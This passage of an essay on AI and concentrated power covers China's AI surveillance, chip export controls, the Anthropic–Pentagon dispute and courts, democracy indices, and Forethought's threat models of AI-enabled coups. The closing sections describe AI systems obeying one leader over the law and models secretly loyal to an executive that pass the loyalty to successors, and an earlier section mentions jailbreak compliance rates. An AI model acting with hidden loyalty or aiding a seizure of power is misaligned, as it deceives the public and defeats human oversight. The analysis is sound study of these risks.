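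It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy more equipment where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the equipment look useless even if it prevented many protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where police had already acquired more facial-recognition AI. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, so the explanation is probably not just that these places were richer or better run.

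Police agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small version of the change Amodei fears, because it leaves fewer officers who could refuse an order.

The companies also benefited. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for ordinary businesses, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. This weakens the argument that autocracies will fall behind because they stifle invention.

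The unrest data come from news reports, so police who became better at hiding protests would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their data end in 2020, before chatbots could read and summarise millions of conversations.

Democracies also buy facial recognition, but their citizens have more power to challenge its use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites British police use of the technology alongside research on Xinjiang. Ed Bridges of Cardiff sued South Wales Police for scanning his face and won on appeal in 2020. A Uyghur in Xinjiang could not have brought such a case. Bridges's victory was modest, because the police later resumed using the technology under tighter rules.

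### Xi's government and Mao's

The Chinese government of 2026 is very different from the one whose Great Leap Forward caused a famine. Private companies build most of China's AI, and the party no longer has villagers melt down their cooking pots to industrialise the country. Mao's successors also tried to stop another leader from gathering as much power as he had. The constitution of 1982 limited the president to two five-year terms, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each handed the party leadership to a successor.

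Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, has undone much of this. In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit. In October 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, with allies in every other seat on its top committee. Three years later the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals ranked directly below Xi in the military command. Xi has not repeated Mao's worst policies, but fewer people could stop him from doing so than before.

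Xi Jinping's handling of COVID is the best recent test of what restrains him. The government kept strict controls for almost three years. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in an apartment building in Xinjiang's capital, people protested in several cities, some of them holding up blank sheets of paper. Within two weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The spread of the virus and the weak economy also contributed, but the protests support a commenter's claim in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* that the Chinese masses can force an unpopular leader back on track. The police later used phone data to track down some of the protesters, and with better AI the police might have found them before they gathered.

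### A citizen of neither country

The person who started that discussion was neither American nor Chinese and wanted to know what life would be like for a foreigner if either government controlled a superintelligence. American elections are only a partial answer, because foreigners can't vote in them.

One reply was that the United States might hold an election or two after powerful AI arrives but before anything becomes permanent, and that voters who had lost their jobs to AI might choose a very different government. Another commenter worried that Americans tend to think their values are right for everyone, whereas a Chinese government might leave foreigners alone as long as they did not threaten China. Someone else expected the Chinese Communist Party to share AI's wealth more equally because it keeps its billionaires under control. The reply was that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism"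 and prefers to spend money on industry.

The most serious objection to the case for American control was that a superintelligence would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage at home as well as abroad, so courts and elections could no longer restrain them. If this is right, American institutions offer protection mainly before anyone controls a superintelligence.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay from Australia, takes the possibility of Chinese control more seriously than most. It suggests that a party nobody could overthrow might relax, since it would have less to fear from dissent, and that most of its subjects might live fairly well, but it acknowledges that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed. The essay still prefers an American lead, because people in a free society can reach better moral views through debate, as they did about slavery and women's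 rights. It attributes the problem to the party's system rather than Chinese values, since Taiwan has a similar culture and a much freer society.

### Which government would stop a dangerous AI

All of this assumes that the AI does what its controller wants. If it might not, it also matters which government would be quicker to shut it down. The June 2026 essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues that it might be the Chinese government, because the party is obsessed with staying in power and would treat an uncontrollable AI as a rival. The Chinese government has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which must slow AI sales. American laboratories, by contrast, ignored a widely signed letter in 2023 that asked them to pause for six months.

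This argument relies on someone telling the leaders that an AI has become dangerous. The essay admits that a worried Chinese engineer would have to report the problem privately to the party and hope it wanted to know. An American engineer could also go to a newspaper. China's grain officials in 1959 had similar reasons to keep quiet, although its hydrogen bomb physicists managed to report failed designs.

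Chinese companies have also published less about safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model is easier to misuse, but little evidence about whether Xi would switch off a system that frightened him.

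### The American lead and the chip controls

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind, though estimates of the gap vary. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from 12 to 14 months, even though the United States had been tightening chip export controls. It concludes that denying China chips may not preserve a lead.

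Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the same small gap. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close by getting around the controls. They have smuggled chips, rented them in other countries, and used thousands of fake accounts to train their own models on the answers of American ones. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It thinks closing the loopholes could increase the American lead to between one and two years.

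Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would profit if they fell behind, so its view of the controls deserves some suspicion. But Chinese executives have also complained about the shortage of chips, and they have no reason to make American policy look good. In August 2026 the United States closed one of the loopholes by extending its rules to Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen as the rule takes effect.

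Amodei compares selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. American policy on these sales has been inconsistent. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later approved sales of a better chip, the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve those sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

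Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and was approving imports case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) describes the first deliveries that August, to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. By 18 November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had American permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

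For part of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. Some people think this shows that the Communist Party is in no great hurry to build superintelligence. It could equally mean that the party expects a long contest and does not want to depend on a supplier its rival can cut off.

### China's proposals for governing AI

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for AI to stay under human control and for every country to have an equal right to develop it, whatever its political system. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, an obvious reference to the American chip controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

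These proposals may appeal to poorer countries, which would have little say in a US-led coalition. They would also suit the Chinese government, because equal rights to chips would help China, which is short of them, and neither proposal explained how foreigners could inspect a Chinese laboratory. Similarly, the Soviet Union proposed in 1946, before it had atomic bombs, that all countries begin by destroying theirs.

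Amodei's coalition has the opposite bias. It would eventually admit any country that met its standards, but the Chinese Communist Party could not meet them without giving up the surveillance that helps keep it in power. Anthropic thinks China will be more willing to cooperate on safety once the United States is far ahead. That might be true if the Chinese government thought it had lost and would get decent terms. But it might instead try to catch up, as Stalin did in 1946 when he ordered his scientists to hurry with the atomic bomb.

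### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that China has a 30% chance of ending up in control of advanced AI and the United States has a 70% chance. China would abuse that control with a probability of 50% and the United States with a probability of 20%. In 60% of cases the abuse would become permanent. The risk of permanent abuse is then

0.6 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 17.4%.

Nearly half of this risk comes from the United States because, although it is much less likely than China to abuse such power, it is much more likely to have it.

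Now suppose the United States races, and the odds of control shift to 20% for China and 80% for the United States. The risk falls to

0.6 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 15.6%.

Racing has reduced the risk by 1.8 percentage points. If racing also made people 1.8 points more likely to lose control of the AI altogether, and that would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship, the two effects would cancel out. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone should accept an even smaller increase in that risk.

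Racing moves 10 points of probability from China to the United States, so the gain is 6 points multiplied by the difference between the two abuse rates.

| Chance China abuses control | Chance the US abuses control | Risk without racing | Risk with racing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 22.8% | 19.2% | −3.6 |
| 50% | 20% | 17.4% | 15.6% | −1.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 25.8% | 25.2% | −0.6 |
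| 50% | 50% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 34.2% | 34.8% | +0.6 |

Someone can therefore be quite sure that Chinese control would be worse and still think racing isn't worthwhile. If the chance of abuse is 50% under Chinese control and 40% under American control, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.6 percentage points to the risk of losing control. But elections might make American abuse easier to reverse. If American abuse became permanent in only 30% of cases, and Chinese abuse still did in 60%, racing would cut the original risk by 2.4 points, from 13.2% to 10.8%.

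The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the danger from racing is far larger than any of these gains. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), a reply to Amodei's coalition plan, he warns that if the United States and China race, "the only winners will be machines". Amodei told ChinaTalk that he also worries about racing, and that the worst case is two countries so evenly matched that neither can risk slowing down. He wants chip controls partly to prevent this. They could shift the odds by holding China back without any American company having to hurry, so the 1.8 points would come with much less of the danger from racing.

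This is a good argument for the controls, but it only works if American companies use some of their lead to be careful, and they have often used China as a reason not to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies pushing the idea of a race in advertisements and at congressional hearings, and quotes an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen uses that idea to argue against AI safety rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that such rules would cost too little to affect who wins.

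The calculation also assumes that whoever is ahead gets lasting control. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do if it developed advanced AI a year before China and China then caught up. It could attack, negotiate or wait, and people who favour racing seldom say which. If it waited, racing would hardly have changed the odds of control, and Americans would have taken the added risk for very little benefit.

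Racing might also raise the chance of American abuse, for instance if a president used the contest with China to demand emergency powers or to make AI companies drop limits on what the government could do with their models. In the original example, a rise from 20% to about 24% would be enough to eliminate the whole gain from racing.

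## The United States government and the AI companies, 2025–2026

In February 2026 the Trump administration tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on how the government could use its AI models. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally. In September, Anthropic and five other companies nevertheless joined Trump in signing promises about AI safety, which he compared to a constitution.

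### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The company's terms let officials use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

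In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. In his memorandum, which the essay *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

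Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision, a problem that better models might solve. On surveillance, he worried that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant. They have never had enough staff to work out from these records where every citizen goes and who they meet, but AI could do it, possibly without breaking any law.

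The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose. It objected to letting a supplier decide, and the administration accused Anthropic of trying to dictate military policy, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

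Anthropic had very little control over how the Pentagon used Claude. Once the government had installed a Claude model on its own systems, Anthropic could not change the model, switch it off or see what officials asked it. The two limits were promises in a contract, and officials could probably have broken them without Anthropic finding out.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.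 The threats were contradictory, since the second implied that the department needed a product the first would label a security risk.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies six months to make the change and threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

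These orders reached far beyond the military. In a ruling that March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that they would have barred the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. They would also have barred a firm that used Claude to answer customers' questions from being a defence contractor. Congress had created the supply chain label to keep out adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had never applied it to an American company.

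Michael wrote the four-page justification on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him they were "very close".

Anthropic's competitors had been more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law and OpenAI's own technical safeguards. Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance.

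### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge each use in a different court, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 9 March, it filed a case in a federal district court in California, challenging the label he had applied under a 2010 law and Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The same day, it challenged a second label, applied under a 2018 law on government purchasing, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

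| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Suspends the public orders and the label under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the label under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | California district court | Strikes down the public orders and the label under the 2010 law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the label under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

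Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had done so without first giving the company a chance to respond. Her best evidence was Michael's justification, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government also kept changing its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government went on to argue that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and nobody explained why the tests would miss the tampering. Lin's order permanently blocks the wider punishment but leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon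 can stop buying Claude*).

The D.C. Circuit's majority saw the dispute as an ordinary disagreement over a contract. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He wrote that the president and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Judge Karen Henderson dissented over what the 2018 law means by a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

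Katsas's point about restrictions is serious. In 2025 the government's disease-control agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An army can't rely on software that might refuse an order during a battle, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is supposed to refuse some orders. This is a good reason to buy a different model, but it doesn't explain why the agency that regulates housing finance also had to stop using Claude, or why Trump and Hegseth wrote so much about the company's politics.

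Lawyers have also criticised the majority's reading of the law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

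For now, the 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's order protects the rest of Anthropic's business. The government has also retreated from Hegseth's original announcement. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* reports that government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

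### Whether a company should be able to say no

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the armed forces, and complained about "unelected tech executives". Amodei, unlike Trump, had not been elected. If one company can forbid a lawful use because of its values, another can forbid something most voters want. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whether or not he was right, it is strange for one businessman to make such a decision during a war.

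Thayer (2026) makes a careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a company sells the armed forces something they depend on and keeps control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure it will work when they need it.

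"All lawful uses" is a weak limit because the administration's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden in 2013, and an appeals court ruled it illegal in 2015. A company that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had no grounds to object until that ruling. The rules on autonomous weapons are also easy to change. The main one, which requires human judgement over the use of force, is a Pentagon directive that the department's leaders can rewrite.

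"Veto" is also too strong a word for what Anthropic had, because its refusal stopped only the use of Claude, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If every leading company had refused, Hegseth would have had a much stronger complaint. Even then, he could have asked Congress for a law that allowed the two uses, and its members would have had to defend their votes.

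So the two principles are mostly compatible. An elected government should be able to choose its suppliers, and a company should be able to decline work it thinks is wrong. Hegseth could have honoured both by ending the contract. He went further, and the damage could have been severe. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Companies that expect such treatment will be more reluctant to refuse government demands.

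People who admire Anthropic's refusal should not count on another, because it depended on the views of one company's leaders. A president allied with a willing AI company would never face such a refusal.

### The promises of 29 September

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the label, Anthropic signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI also signed. Trump signed it as well. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

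The four-point document covers the companies' most advanced models. Each company is to keep "robust internal controls", including monitoring what its models can do. Its board is to oversee this work, and independent auditors are to check it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that the agreement allows for a federal law later.

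CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the agreement is voluntary. A company that ignored it would suffer some embarrassment, but the agreement itself carries no fine, and a citizen could not sue to enforce it. Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "it's almost like a constitution in a way". The comparison is poor because a constitution limits the government, whereas the reported promises cover only what the companies will do. None of them would have stopped Hegseth's ultimatum in February.

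The audits matter most, because outsiders otherwise have to take a company's word about its own controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, thinks the deal has a giant loophole because someone needs to audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but she is right to worry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. An AI company that picks its own auditor could likewise avoid the strict ones. Two days after the signing, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online posts, published an open letter on the same problem, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

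Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the agreement is in many ways a positive step towards industry self-regulation, although it leaves some questions unanswered. Companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks as their models change, whereas Congress might take years to pass a law and then get it wrong. Public promises also give employees and journalists something definite to hold the companies to. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a voluntary agreement, but much weaker arguments for stopping there, because the companies can revise their promises just as quickly if keeping them becomes expensive.

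### What each check did

The courts did the most to restrain the administration. Lin suspended the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government obeyed her, which a government no longer bound by its constitution would not have done. The D.C. Circuit was slower. In early March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, and the court ruled in September, about three weeks after that deadline. If Anthropic had won there, the ruling would still have come after the removal was due to be complete.

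The D.C. Circuit's April order is more worrying than the delay. According to Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with the Pentagon "during an active military conflict". Judges often defer to the executive in wartime, with good reason, since they know little about military operations. But a president could use a war or an emergency to escape their control.

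Party explains the rulings only in part. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who made up the majority in Washington. But Henderson, who was appointed to the D.C. Circuit by a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, voted against the Trump administration.

Congress's most useful work was the 2010 law, which requires the secretary to decide in writing that no milder measure would work and to explain that decision to congressional committees. Hegseth sent the letters without describing any milder measures he had considered. The committees did not stop him, but Lin cited the omission against him in August.

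California went further than the White House agreement exactly a year before that agreement was signed. On 29 September 2025, its governor signed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States can't do much about the armed forces in any case, because they can't give orders to federal agencies.

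Journalists reported the dispute before the deadline, while the two sides were still negotiating. The publicity did not protect Anthropic from the ban and may have helped provoke it, but it gave Lin much of her evidence of retaliation.

A group of retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed briefs in support of Anthropic. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, later supported a rehearing. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their competitor, which took some courage because their employers sell to the government. But OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract, and its staff, who had threatened to leave together over Altman's dismissal in 2023, made no such threat over the contract.

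Americans voted for a new Congress on 3 November, more than eight months after the ban. Its members take their seats in January 2027, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. Voters can punish a government for how it treats an AI company, but elections come too slowly to protect the company from ruin.

### Measuring American democracy

Some researchers try to measure the whole political system rather than judge it from one dispute. The best-known attempt comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its *Democracy Report 2026* classes the United States as an electoral democracy, meaning a country with real elections but weaker limits on those who win them. This is the first time in more than fifty years that the country has not been classed as a liberal democracy. The American score fell by 24% during 2025, and the country's rank dropped from 20th to 51st out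 of 179.

V-Dem asks several experts on each country to answer detailed questions, such as how often the government obeys court rulings it dislikes. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are consistently harsher or more generous than others. V-Dem combines the answers into an electoral score E and a liberal score L, each between 0 and 1. L covers civil liberties and the power of courts and the legislature to restrain the executive. The Liberal Democracy Index is

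0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

The last term means that good elections count for less when nothing restrains the winner. If a country scores 0.8 on both elections and L, its index is about 0.66. If L then falls to 0.6 while elections stay as fair, the index falls to 0.54, a drop of 18%. Something similar happened in the United States, where V-Dem found that the sharpest decline was in Congress's ability to restrain the president.

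The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned such measures in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They looked at facts that don't depend on experts' opinions, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier after reading so much about democracy in crisis. V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism and found little evidence of it, and that modern leaders often weaken democracy in ways that simple counts don't capture.

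The simple counts would be of little help for the United States in 2025. The party in power lost the presidency in 2024, so American democracy looks healthy by that measure, and the next presidential election is not until 2028. Little and Meng's warning still applies to the size of the fall. Most American political scientists dislike Trump, and their alarm might account for part of the 24% drop in one year.

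Trump's supporters could make a different objection, which better surveys would not resolve. They think an elected president should control the executive branch, and that officials and judges who obstruct him are thwarting the voters. V-Dem's formula counts those obstacles as part of democracy. People who agree with V-Dem will see the D.C. Circuit's ruling as a failed check, while Hegseth's defenders will see it as voters getting the government they chose. The 2026 report covers events only through 2025, so V-Dem's experts have yet to score the year of the Anthropic dispute.

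## How a few people could use AI to take over a state

A court order restrains a president only if officials, police officers and soldiers act on it. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag out the members, and that he had not done so. Other soldiers moved slowly, 190 members reached the chamber and voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

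Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, sent tanks to his own congress in April 1992. The army obeyed him, and he governed for another eight years. Both he and Yoon broke their constitutions. Fujimori was far more popular than Yoon, and his commanders were also willing to carry out his plan. A president whose soldiers were obedient AI systems could count on them to carry out such a plan.

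### What rulers need from other people

Rulers need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of modern political freedom to these needs. Governments built schools because they wanted skilled workers, and their need for motivated soldiers gave them a reason to grant ordinary people political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the same pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

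Dictators need people too, at least to staff the secret police, but this gives everyone else only weak protection. Mao's officials kept collecting grain from starving villages, and the one senior leader who objected lost his job. Still, a ruler who depends on people cannot ruin all of them indefinitely, and he always has to worry about an uprising or a coup.

Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on income from a resource rather than taxes. Such a government can leave its people untaxed, which gives them less reason to demand a say, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the richest families loyal. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and Norwegians still pay high taxes and serve in the army, so it is a poor guide to how a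 government would behave if it needed nothing from its citizens.

### Drexler's warning in 1986

The American engineer Eric Drexler described such a government in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Most of the book is about molecular machines, which Drexler thought could one day build almost anything from individual atoms, including copies of themselves. A state with these machines, and advanced AI to design what they built, could multiply its factories and weapons very quickly without hiring anyone.

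Drexler argued that states had always needed people because their power depended on human labour. Mass murder had also been expensive and difficult to organise, though twentieth-century governments had killed millions of their own citizens. Advanced machines would remove a tyrant's practical reason for keeping workers alive and make it easier to kill them. Drexler therefore thought a state with such machines would be more likely to kill its people than to enslave them.

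The political argument requires only machines that can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and AI with ordinary robots might be enough. It does not depend on Drexler's self-copying machines, which nobody has built and which the chemist Richard Smalley, among others, argued could not work.

### Losing influence without a coup

Drexler was thinking of tyrants, but Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose their influence without anyone plotting against them. Governments would adopt AI because it would be cheaper and faster than human officials and would not take bribes, and because a country that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals.

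Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would get most of their taxes from the profits it generated, and would have less reason to pay for schools or worry about what workers wanted. Automated police could identify a protest before it started and would obey orders to break it up. AI might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to understand without its help.

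Life might seem to be improving while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could get better. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a version of this future to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In it, American voters are getting rich and elect whichever candidate offers them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and what people see in the news.

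This may be too pessimistic about voting. Pensioners mostly don't work or serve in armies, yet many democracies spend more on them than on children because pensioners vote. But those countries still need millions of younger people, many of whom expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody has seen whether elections still constrain a government that doesn't need its voters to work or fight. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI companies to spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying, so voters might have to act before they notice much wrong. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

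*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes a future in which a few people hold most of the power from one in which a great many AI systems hold it. A coup would lead much more directly to the first.

### How AI could replace accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how a few people could use AI to seize power. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Someone who seizes power today needs helpers with these skills, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plot. The paper describes three ways AI could make these helpers unnecessary.

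**AI loyal to one leader.** An institution could openly replace its staff with AI that obeys the person at the top. This might happen without anyone intending a coup. In one hypothetical example, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival country, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out an illegal order.

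In another example, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts his instructions first and checks only briefly whether they are legal. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him go ahead. Managers at an AI company might make a similar choice and train an AI that does engineering work to do anything legal, because stricter ethical rules would slow it down. The AI would then help with harmful requests that lawmakers had not foreseen.

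An AI could have a **hidden loyalty**, appearing to serve the public while secretly working for one person. A chief executive who had already replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and no human employee would need to know. The new model would help design its successor, which would have the same loyalty, and eventually an army might buy weapons that ran on a later model in the series.

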